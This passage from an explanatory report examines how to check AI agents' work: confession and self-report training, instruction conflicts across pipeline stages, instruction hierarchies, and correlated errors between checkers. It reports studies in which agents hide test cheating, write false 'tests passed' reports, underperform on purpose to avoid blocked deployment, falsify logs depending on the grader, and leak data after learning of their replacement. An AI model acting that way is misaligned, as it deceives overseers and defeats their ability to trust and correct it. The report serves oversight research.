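| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

Like OpenAI's 4.4%, these are shares of all runs. The trained GPT-4.1 still completed side tasks when told to, so the improvement came from its reporting them. If it succeeded as often as before, about 11% (6 / 56) of its successful violations went unreported. It almost never called the tool on harmless runs.

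The researchers compared these reports with an equally capable outside monitor, a second GPT-4.1 that judged the agent's outputs with a 5% false alarm rate. Self-reporting left fewer violations undetected, whether or not the monitor could read the agent's private reasoning. Self-reporting still did better after the researchers trained the monitor on the same runs.

The two checks also caught different cases. The monitor missed 38–46% of the violations the agents reported. Self-reports did better where each action looked normal by itself, as with a series of overpriced flights or a security hole inside ordinary code. The monitor did as well or better where a single action revealed the violation, such as downloading malware. A company could therefore gain from using both, though the gain depends on how often both miss the same cases.

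The comparison is somewhat unfair to a second-party checker with a good log. Part of the agent's advantage was that it had read the hidden instruction, while the monitor had to infer the intent from the agent's actions. A company can give a reviewer the same information by logging it. In the nightly job, the work log records every instruction and its source, so a reviewer would see a planted side task directly.

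### Errors that the model has not noticed

Rewarding a model for confessing can't make it report a mistake it doesn't know about. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. This suggests that few of them were deceptive, but it also means that confessions have the same weakness as self-review. If the agent thinks that leaving the mailing list counts as asking to close an account, it will list instruction 2 as fulfilled.

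Deliberate shortcuts are different because the model has usually identified the problem. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave agents programming tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass every test only by breaking the specification or editing the test. In 97% of 467 cheating runs, the agent identified the contradiction in its reasoning, but only 30% of the reports clearly explained it. In 34% of the runs, the agent identified the conflict and either said nothing or misrepresented its code. Training models to disclose faults like these could help a great deal.

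### False confessions

A confession can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about four traits, including inventing citations, that nobody had trained into it. The model confessed to each trait on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0–2.5% for two Qwen models. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted trait made a specific, alarming confession whose details came largely from the question.

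An AI's report of success is not reliable by itself. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a pilot in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to write a report on each programming task. In 5 of 40 runs, the model used its first command to write both the code and a report that the tests had passed, before any test had run. The tests then failed and the model corrected all five reports, so the original claims remained only in the record of its commands.

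A self-report is therefore the system's testimony about what it did, and a reviewer should look for the log entry that supports it. This is easier when the report names a particular action. A reviewer can check "I tried to erase three accounts under a legal hold" against entry 131 of the nightly log, but can't check "I may not have been fully careful" because it doesn't name an action to look for.

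### Newer models, without special training

The training experiments used older models, from GPT-5 Thinking back to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the agents mostly misbehaved because researchers told them to. Lee and colleagues partly addressed the second limitation by testing trained agents with a prompt that gave them a goal but never told them to misbehave. The agents were in charge of a company mailbox, where they discovered that an executive wanted to replace them. In one run, the agent leaked confidential information to a competitor and also called the reporting tool. Reporting improved as the researchers added training examples.

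No results of confession training on a 2026 model appear to be public. There are tests of how current models report without special training, and they vary enormously. These are the results of Ozer and Nti for the five models that cheated, with 120 runs each:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Clearly explained the conflict | Knew and did not disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 98 |
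| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 | 32 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 | 13 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 runs. The last two columns come from an analysis that the researchers designed after reading the transcripts. Those columns are based on the joint verdict of two AI judges, one of which was GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

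Ghosh found that models were much more likely to disclose cheating when asked to report on their work. On another set of impossible programming tasks, Claude models cheated in 55 runs by writing code that handled the faulty test as a special case. In 52 of these runs, Sonnet and Opus didn't mention the special case while working, mostly because they wrote no visible text. When Ghosh asked for a final report on what they had changed, why, and what the user should know, all three models disclosed it every time. An AI judge that read only these reports identified all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to the record of the run caught 27.

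The wording of the request invited disclosure, and the tasks were small, but a company can add such a question to the end of every job at almost no cost. The agents in Ozer and Nti's experiment wrote their reports as part of submitting their work, when a frank account might have put acceptance at risk. Ghosh asked after the code had passed, which resembles the separation in the confessions method. However, the two experiments used mostly different models, and comparing them can't establish that the timing made the difference.

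### What the training teaches

It is unclear how much confession training adds if some models already disclose their faults when asked. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Confessions changed little when the model had done nothing wrong, but when it had, the trained model more often named a specific objective it had failed to meet, while the untrained model more often said it was unsure. This is an improvement for a reviewer, but a report that is more thorough or decisive isn't necessarily more honest.

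Results on one test appeared to get worse. The model had a reason to perform badly on purpose, because a high score would have stopped its deployment. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly give the reason.

A model might also learn to be honest only when it expects a reward for honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested models from OpenAI's o3 line after giving them different beliefs about what the grader rewarded. A late version broke its promises in only 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, far less often than when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Its willingness to falsify logs also depended on its beliefs about the grader. A system message that requests a confession strongly hints that honesty is rewarded, which could make confessions reliable in practice, but only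 while the model expects someone to score them. A convincing test would start with a model that lies in its reports and check whether training stops the lies even when the model believes nobody is grading it.

*Split Personality Training* addresses the side effects of such training by confining the honest reporting to an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the main model works. The training then can't change how the model does its job, whereas self-report fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 less obedient. Lee and colleagues saw a worse side effect in one of the alternatives they tested, where training a model to ignore malicious side tasks also cut its compliance with harmless system instructions from 97% to 4%. Their own method left ordinary behaviour almost unchanged.

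Self-reports also can't yet replace reading the chain of thought. When Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the confession instead of, or alongside, the chain of thought, it did better on some tests but worse in many cases. Some of those tests checked whether a hint had influenced the answer, which isn't a violation and has no obvious place in a confession. The fixed format is also a limitation, because a model may answer honestly about every instruction on its list and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. But the chain of thought may become harder to rely on, and OpenAI calls for auditing techniques that go beyond it in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra.

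## Why does catching conflicting instructions take a view of the whole pipeline?

An agent could report honestly on each of its instructions and still miss that nobody could have followed them all. An *instruction conflict* is a set of instructions that an agent can obey one at a time but not all together. A reviewer who sees only one of these instructions cannot find the conflict, however carefully they read. The conflicting instructions often belong to different parts of the *pipeline*, which means all the stages a job passes through, with the instructions, settings and agents of each stage.

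### Two logs that both look correct

Suppose the company rewrites two of the nightly job's twelve instructions. Instruction 4, at the deletion stage, now reads "Erase all personal data of customers who left more than two years ago." Instruction 7, at the billing stage, now reads "Keep every invoice, with the customer's name, for seven years." The agent erases 37 former customers from the customer table at 2 a.m. At 4 a.m., it confirms that the invoice archive is complete, including the customers' names.

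A privacy officer who reads the deletion log finds 37 customers due for erasure and 37 rows changed. A finance manager who reads the billing log finds every invoice in place. Both logs are accurate, so both people approve. But the archive still holds the 37 names that the company now believes it has erased. Reading either log more closely would not reveal the fault, which only appears when somebody compares the deletion instruction with the billing instruction.

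### Counting the pairs

Twelve instructions make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. A reviewer of one stage sees three instructions, which make three pairs, so four such reviewers cover 12 pairs, or 18%. Nobody checks the other 54 pairs, each of which spans two stages, and the clash over the 37 names is in one of them.

Coverage falls as the job grows. If each stage has m instructions and the whole job has n, the stage reviewers cover this share of the pairs:

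(m − 1) / (n − 1)

Reviewing each stage separately checks 2/11 of the instruction pairs in the nightly job. For a job with ten stages of ten instructions each, it checks 9/99 of the pairs, or about 9%, and leaves 4,500 unchecked.

These figures are shares of instruction pairs. The share of conflicts that fall within a single stage is probably higher, because instructions in the same stage are more likely to concern the same data. For example, the original instruction 4 covers "every closed account", while instruction 5 protects accounts under a legal hold. Read literally, they conflict whenever a closed account is under a hold. A reviewer of the deletion stage sees both instructions and can treat the hold as an exception.

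### When every pair passes

In their original form, the twelve instructions also contain a conflict that comparing them two at a time would miss. Instruction 4 requires the agent to erase the name and address of every closed account before the deletion stage ends. Instruction 7 requires it to send a final invoice to the owner of every newly closed account, and instruction 8 allows it to take names and addresses only from the live customer database. By the time billing starts, that database no longer contains the addresses needed for the invoices.

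Instructions 4, 7 and 8 conflict only when all three apply. Without instruction 4, the address would still be there. Without instruction 7, the agent would not need it, and without instruction 8, the agent could take it from an archive of old invoices. Twelve instructions make 220 possible groups of three, and each of the four stage reviewers sees only one of those groups.

The same problem arises with factual claims. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) points out that a set of claims can be contradictory even when every pair in it is compatible, and that checking every subset is infeasible. Twelve instructions have 4,083 subsets of two or more, and thirty have over a billion.

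### Conflicts with settings

The three-way conflict depends on the order of the stages, which is a setting, not an instruction. If billing ran before deletion, the agent could obey all three instructions. A reviewer who collects only the instructions will miss how the order contributes to the conflict.

A single instruction can conflict with a single setting. If the company's backup system keeps a copy of the customer table for 90 days, an agent told to erase a customer's data can't fully do so until the 90 days are up. A setting can also be more permissive than the instructions. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, for instance, the prompt ruled out internet access, but the network allowed it.

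*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screens, using tasks they should have declined. UI-Venus-1.5-8B, a small model, handled 0.85% of cases correctly when the instruction contradicted itself, and 1.95% when it contradicted what was on the screen. Prompting the model to consider whether the task was feasible raised these figures only to 2.19% and 4.00%. A method that changes the model's activations raised them to 44% and 67%, but lowered its score on feasible tasks by about three percentage points. Larger models probably do better, but a reminder in the prompt seems a weak safeguard.

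### Contradictions in real prompts

A *system prompt* contains an agent's standing instructions from its developer. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) examined the system prompts of three coding agents. In Claude Code's 1,490-line prompt, a general section required the agent to always use TodoWrite, a task-list tool, but the sections on committing code and opening pull requests prohibited it. Mason attributes the conflict to separate teams, or the same people at different times, writing the sections without anyone testing them together.

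Mason's example from Google's Gemini CLI is closer to the nightly job, because each part works by itself. One tool saves a user's preferences. Another part of the prompt sets the format for summarising a conversation that has grown too long, and that format has no field for saved preferences. Mason predicts from the prompt's text that the summary will lose them, but the study did not run the agents.

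Short files have the same problem. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) studied the files where software projects keep instructions for coding agents. One file required new components to go in `packages/ui/components`, then gave `packages/components` as the place to create them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes a deliberately flawed prompt for an assistant that schedules medical appointments. One line forbids scheduling without the patient's explicit consent on record. Another tells the assistant to give urgent cases the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient. OpenAI's corrected version assigns the slot "after informing the patient". This leaves part of the conflict in place, because a patient who has been informed of an appointment hasn't necessarily consented to it.

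According to the guide, contradictions can harm GPT-5 more than other models because it uses reasoning effort trying to reconcile them. Several early users found contradictions when they reviewed their prompts, and got much better results after removing them. In its guidance for GPT-5.1, OpenAI also recommends checking for conflicting instructions.

*Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) argues that reading the files can show that two claims conflict, but not whether the agent will ever run into the conflict. The three-way conflict in the nightly job, for example, has no effect until a customer closes an account. A month of clean logs might only mean that nobody closed one, so somebody has to check the instructions as well as the logs.

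### How to check a set of instructions

1. Collect every instruction with its source, version and rank, along with the settings that permit, limit or order the agent's actions.
2. Put each one into a common form: when it applies, what it touches and what must result.
3. Group the entries that touch the same object or action.
4. For each group, try to describe one course of action that satisfies every entry. If there is none, remove any entry whose removal leaves the conflict in place, until only the entries that cause it remain.
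5. If the remaining entries have different ranks, apply the ranking and record which instruction gave way. If the ranks are equal, ask the people responsible for the instructions.
6. Repeat the check on the repaired set.

The common form in step 2 resembles one in *SkillConsist* (2026), a system that compares what an agent's add-on packages claim to do with what they actually do. It records each behaviour as a condition, an affected object, an effect and a source location. In the nightly job, these entries touch the names and addresses of closed accounts:

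| Entry | When it applies | What it touches | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 4 | Before the deletion stage ends | Personal details of closed accounts | Erased |
| Instruction 5 | Account under a legal hold | The whole account | Unchanged |
| Instruction 7 | Account closed since the last run | The account's owner | Receives a final invoice |
| Instruction 8 | During billing | Source of names and addresses | Live database only |
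| Instruction 11 | During reporting | The morning report | No personal data |
| Setting | Every night | Order of stages | Deletion before billing |

Grouping leaves five instructions, which cuts the pairs to check from 66 to 10 and the triples from 220 to 10. No course of action satisfies all five for an account that closed today and isn't under a hold. Removing instruction 5 or 11 doesn't resolve the conflict, but removing any of the other three does, so the conflict is among those three. The privacy, finance and data-quality teams would probably agree to swap the two stages, because they could then keep all three instructions. The company would first have to check that nothing else depends on the current order.

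Mason used a similar filter on Claude Code's prompt, after dividing it into 56 blocks. Applying five rules to every pair of blocks, in both orders, would have taken 15,680 checks. Comparing only blocks with relevant subjects and types of command reduced this to between 100 and 200. The analysis found 21 problems, four of them direct contradictions, and Mason judged that a program could have detected 20 of the 21 without a language model. But Mason both labelled the problems and reported the result, and had no independent list to compare them with, so nobody knows how many the method missed.

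A filter can also discard a real conflict. "Send the owner an invoice" doesn't mention an address, so a program that matched words would leave instruction 7 out of the group. The person or model that fills in the table has to know that an invoice needs an address.

Many of the conflicts that such checks flag are harmless. An automatic search of AGENTS.md files flagged 28 conflicts, and one of the study's authors confirmed 16 by hand. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), two language models with several prompts flagged 120 contradictions in ten privacy policies, of which 18 were genuine. None of the 18 was found by every combination of model and prompt, so a second pass may find more, depending on how much its errors overlap with those of the first. A false alarm rate of 5% per pair would give about three false alarms among the nightly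 job's 66 pairs, which a person could easily sort out, but nearly 250 among 4,950 pairs.

### What a ranking can settle

Developers train many models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of sources that determines which instruction takes priority. The system prompt typically outranks the user, and the user outranks text returned by tools. Models from 2024 often failed to follow this ranking. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with contradictory demands, such as at least ten sentences in the system prompt and fewer than five in the user's message. The models met a single demand 74.8–90.8% of the time, but when two clashed, they followed the higher-ranked one and not the other in 9.6–45.8% of cases on average. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider set of tasks. When instructions conflicted, GPT-4o's score fell from 91.9 to 70.0,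 and the best open model scored 47.8.

Training helps models follow the instruction hierarchy. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%.

But a hierarchy with a few fixed levels doesn't help when the conflicting instructions are on the same level. The nightly job's harness delivers the privacy team's instructions and the finance team's in the same way, so the model has no trained reason to prefer either. The company could add its own ranking to the prompt. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with up to twelve levels. In its coding tasks, each prompt contained twelve style instructions with numbered ranks, and an answer passed only if the code worked and obeyed every winning instruction. Across all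 853 tasks, which also included non-coding ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate, 42.7%. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels.

More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%, and models released since then may do better. The scoring is also strict, since one wrong indentation fails the whole answer. More worryingly, slightly changing the rank numbers while keeping their order changed whether a task passed in at least 8% of cases for five of six models. If the company already knows which instruction should take priority, it is safer to remove the other before the agent starts than to have the model work it out every night.

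Without an effective ranking of instructions, the layout of the prompt may determine which one a model follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and changed how they were presented to 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72–95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, that range fell to 23–63%. An update to the harness that merged two messages could therefore change which team's instruction the agent follows, even if nobody edited an instruction, so a reviewer needs to see the instructions as the model received them.

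Settling a conflict by ranking also always means overriding an instruction. If the company put privacy first, finance second and data quality third, the agent would set aside instruction 8 and look for addresses in some older source. Swapping the two stages satisfies everyone, but an agent that only applies the ranking would never propose it.

### Noticing a conflict without mentioning it

Models are fairly good at finding conflicts when asked to. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added requirements to 100 writing tasks that contradicted existing ones, such as at least ten sentences for an email that had to contain exactly five. When asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 reached an F1 score of 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 87.3%, while guessing would have scored about 49%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% when the conflicting requirements were of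 the same kind, but only 74.6% when they were of different kinds, such as a keyword and a phrase. This gap had almost disappeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Models are much less likely to mention a conflict between instructions while doing a task than when asked about it directly. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) assigned five small and mid-size models two opposing roles of equal standing, such as a buyer and a seller. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of replies when asked whether the roles were compatible, but in only 22% when given ordinary tasks. Another 36% of replies to the ordinary tasks hinted at some tension. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents whose stored memory of a user's preferences contradicted a set procedure. Other experiments tested which instruction models followed and counted how often they mentioned a conflict.

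| Experiment | Models | Replies or runs that raised the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, one or two conflicts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |
| The same tasks | GPT-4o | At most 2.5% |
| *Silent Arbitration* | Five small and mid-size models | 22% |
| Geng and colleagues | Six models from 2024 | 0.1–20.3%, depending on the model |
| *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* | Agents with memory and set procedures | 11% |
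| Laddha and colleagues | 14 open-weight models | At most 2.9% |

The experiments used different measures, and the table includes no 2026 flagship model, so these figures can't predict how often a current agent would point out conflicting instructions. Still, every experiment suggests that models usually don't mention the conflict.

For agents, part of the reason may be that they can act without writing any text. In the memory experiment, agents settled the conflict by calling a tool in 887 runs, and in 876 of those they wrote no text with the call. The log of such a run shows what the agent did but contains nothing to suggest that it had a choice. When given an instruction meant to help them resolve conflicts, the agents complied more often but mentioned the conflict less.

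A reply can also look balanced while favouring one role. Of 4,348 replies in *Silent Arbitration* that an AI judge classed as compromises, 35% leaned towards one role. Of the compromises between buyer and seller, 62% favoured the buyer.

Mason argues that the agent that resolves a conflict cannot also detect it, because the judgment that lets a model work around a contradiction also stops it from recognising one. This claim is too strong, because models recognise many conflicts when asked. The evidence better supports a separate step in which a model only looks for conflicts. The model that resolves the conflicts could also do this step, preferably before the job starts.

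A standing instruction to look for conflicts can cause false alarms. When He and colleagues told GPT-4o to check for conflicts and ask for clarification if it found one, the share of conflicting instructions it queried rose from 1% to 96%, but it also queried 40% of instructions that contained no conflict. Across the four models tested, all from 2024, the false alarm rate was 22–53%. An agent that stops overnight for a false alarm may leave the whole job unfinished. The company could have it stop only before irreversible steps, such as erasing data, and note other suspected conflicts in its report.

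### What a full view costs

Reading everything at once is difficult for both models and people. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* describes prompts that give a model all the claims at once as increasingly brittle as the set grows. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research in which readers struggled to notice contradictions between distant parts of long, unfamiliar texts. Splitting up the material has drawbacks too, since the models that Chen and colleagues tested did worse when they read a log one step at a time.

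Giving a reviewer the logs of all four stages creates a security risk, because anyone who takes over the reviewer's account can also read the customer records, legal holds and invoices in them. Read-only access and replacing names with account numbers both limit the damage.

A model that reviews the full log also reads text from outsiders, such as a customer's message, which may contain instructions. In one *IHEval* test, GPT-4o's score fell from 99% to 62.5% when a tool's output contained a conflicting instruction. Training has made newer models better at resisting such instructions, but attackers still have reason to target a reviewer with wide access.

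As in any log review, the agent's own explanations can also sway the reviewer. If the agent writes at the billing stage, "No address on file, so no invoice is due," a reviewer may accept the missing invoice, even though instruction 7 has no exception for missing addresses.

### A shared register of instructions

Finding a conflict between instructions usually requires only the instructions and the relevant settings, not customer data or the agent's reasoning. For the nightly job, the instructions and settings would fit on a page. The company could therefore keep reviewing each stage separately and add a shared register, a single list where every team enters its instructions and settings before they take effect. Each entry would have the fields from the table above, plus an owner, a rank and a version number.

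| | Stage-by-stage review | Stage review plus register | Full view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of instructions within view | 12 of 66 | 66 of 66 | 66 of 66 |
| Triples within view | 4 of 220 | 220 of 220 | 220 of 220 |
| When it can find a conflict between stages | Never, except by luck | Before the job runs | Before or after, depending on when the reviewer reads the instructions |
| Customer data each reviewer sees | One stage | One stage | All stages |
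| How the agent settled a conflict between stages | Visible only in fragments | Visible only in fragments | Visible |

The register also makes each change easy to check. If the finance team rewrites instruction 7, only the 11 pairs and 55 triples that include it need rechecking. The owners' names show who has to meet if instructions conflict.

A register is useful only if its entries are accurate, and a team might change a prompt but forget to update the register. The harness can catch this by comparing each instruction it delivers with the register and refusing to start a stage if the versions differ. Unrecorded changes to settings are harder to catch because settings are spread over many systems, and the backup team may not know that its 90-day copies matter to the privacy team.

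Some instructions can't be in the register because they arrive during the run. One agent may hand a task to another with a new condition, or a customer may email to ask for a copy of data that an agent is about to erase. The register also contains what the teams wrote, which may differ from what the agent understood. In these cases, somebody still has to read the whole log.

For a job like the nightly one, the register is the better everyday check. The company could review the whole pipeline only on a sample of nights and on any night after a change to an instruction, a setting or the order of the stages. The reviewer should start with accounts that passed through more than one stage. Following a single closed account from intake to billing would reveal the missing invoice in a few minutes, even to someone who didn't know about instruction 8.

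## How much does a second checker add?

Suppose the company has collected 1,000 known problems from past runs. The agent's self-review misses 300 of them, and a second checker misses 200. A problem counts as caught if either checker flags it, so only problems that both miss get through.

If the second checker does as well on self-review's 300 misses as on everything else, it misses 20% of them, and 60 problems (6%) get through. This is usually too optimistic, because a problem that is hard for one checker tends to be hard for the other. *Correlated errors* are errors that two checkers make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. They raise the joint miss rate J, the share of problems that both miss, to

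J = ab + r·√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here a is self-review's miss rate, b is the second checker's, and r is the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, knowing that one checker missed a problem doesn't help predict whether the other did, and both miss a share ab of the problems. The square root is the product of two standard deviations, √(a(1 − a)) and √(b(1 − b)), which measure how much each checker's result varies from problem to problem. Multiplying it by r gives the joint misses beyond ab. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds exactly for any two checkers.

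In the example, the square root is √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 0.183.

| Correlation r | Problems that both miss, out of 1,000 | Extra problems that the second checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 240 |
| 0.1 | 78 | 222 |
| 0.25 | 106 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 152 | 148 |
| 0.76 (the maximum here) | 200 | 100 |

At r = 0.5, the joint miss rate is about 15%. The second checker halves the number of problems that get through, but the company would have expected a much larger reduction if it had multiplied the two miss rates. The correlation can't exceed 0.76 because the two checkers can't jointly miss more problems than the second one misses alone. At 0.76, the second checker catches everything that self-review catches, so the company could drop self-review.

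A less accurate checker can be the better choice. One that misses 30% of problems but has a correlation of only 0.1 with self-review leaves 111 problems undetected, compared with 152 for one that misses 20% at a correlation of 0.5. To estimate the correlation, the company needs both checkers' verdicts on many of the same problems. With only 50 known problems, the expected number of joint misses is 3 if the checkers are independent and about 8 if the correlation is 0.5, and chance could easily hide that difference.

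### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of that assumption.

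Researchers had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

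Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The paper's test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Drawing the programs from two universities didn't prevent this, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

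Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, but suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that debugging may remove random slips and leave the misconceptions that people share. If debugging does have this effect, a careful self-review would leave mostly errors that a second checker is likely to share.

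The result came from a single small problem, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it never works. Some proponents of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

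In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Using different agent systems often made no difference. Among the 158 pairs of programs that came from different systems and both failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

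Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But most of this gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times, while the 95th percentile barely fell, from 429 to 419. By the same logic, a second checker should help a lot when the first makes unusual mistakes, and much less when both share a misconception.

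### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
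|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were more accurate. The link with accuracy held even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. When one model graded the others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too.

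Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the measure has to correct for this. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions. If they err independently, both are right or both are wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The older measure that Goel and colleagues built on is

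(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models are in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. The newer version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigned to each answer.

Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. In a separate test, nine models graded the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher grades to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy. Having a different model review an agent's work therefore doesn't fully remove the bias towards familiar work.

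Several papers report correlations between models' errors, which are closer to the r in the formula than either of these measures. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) does so for rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does so for forecasts. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had models decide whether one statement follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two replies.

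| Comparison | Error correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers from the same small model | 0.73–0.91 | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* |
| Answers from two different small models | 0.37–0.60 | The same |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | Kohli |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues |
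| Leading models paired with small open-weight ones | 0.07 | Hossain and colleagues |

A different model is clearly a more independent checker than a second run of the same one, at least on estimation tasks. Choosing a model from a different developer may add little beyond that. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the average correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Human forecasters seem to differ more from each other, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives their typical correlation as 0.1–0.3.

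The errors of strong and weak models have a low correlation, so pairing the two reduces shared errors, but it also produces many more disagreements. Two leading judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, with an error correlation of r = 0.56, are both wrong on about 4.8% of cases. Replacing one of them with a small model that is wrong 34% of the time, with r = 0.07, lowers this to about 3.6%. It also raises the share of cases on which the judges disagree from 6% to 35%, and somebody has to settle each one.

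Adding more models also brings diminishing returns. Kohli uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated judges are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between pairs of judges. For nine judges and r = 0.39, the result is about 2.2, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The same measure was 5.8 for human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and the best single model did about as well as the whole panel.

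Even the average correlation can make a large panel look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on 3.3% of questions, but a standard statistical model based on their average pairwise correlation predicted 0.11%. The formula for J is exact for two checkers, but a company with three or more has to count how often all of them fail together.

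None of these experiments had models review agent logs. The correlation could be lower for log review if a reviewer can look up the database's records, or higher if every reviewer reads the same misleading entry.

### What independence consists of

Each part of a checker's independence protects against a different kind of failure.

| Part of independence | Protects against | In the nightly job |
|---|---|---|
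| Different model and training | Shared misconceptions | The reviewer doesn't read "asked to leave" as including people who left the mailing list |
| Separate context | Leniency towards the reviewer's own work, and commitment to an earlier plan | The reviewer hasn't spent the night carrying out the deletions |
| Own access to the evidence | False or missing log entries, and false premises in the prompt | The reviewer queries the database and the legal team's list of holds |
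| Different incentives | Reasons to approve bad work | The reviewer's pay or training reward doesn't depend on the job finishing |
| Power to stop the work | Findings that nobody acts on | The reviewer can halt the billing stage |

A checker's access to the evidence may well matter more to its independence than the choice of model, though companies tend to focus on the model. When an agent wrongly reports "412 accounts erased", two very different models that read the report will make the same mistake if neither can see the database's count.

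Averages can hide the value of a check that uses its own evidence. According to *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), Kohli's measure isn't designed to detect a check that helps only in a small, identifiable group of cases. For example, a comparison with the legal team's list adds nothing on most nights, but it may be the only check that works when the nightly job's copy of the list is out of date.

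A checker that can stop the work can do damage if it is wrong. The company can limit this risk by letting the checker pause an action but not change it, as with the reviewer in *LoopSkill*.

### Who should be the second checker?

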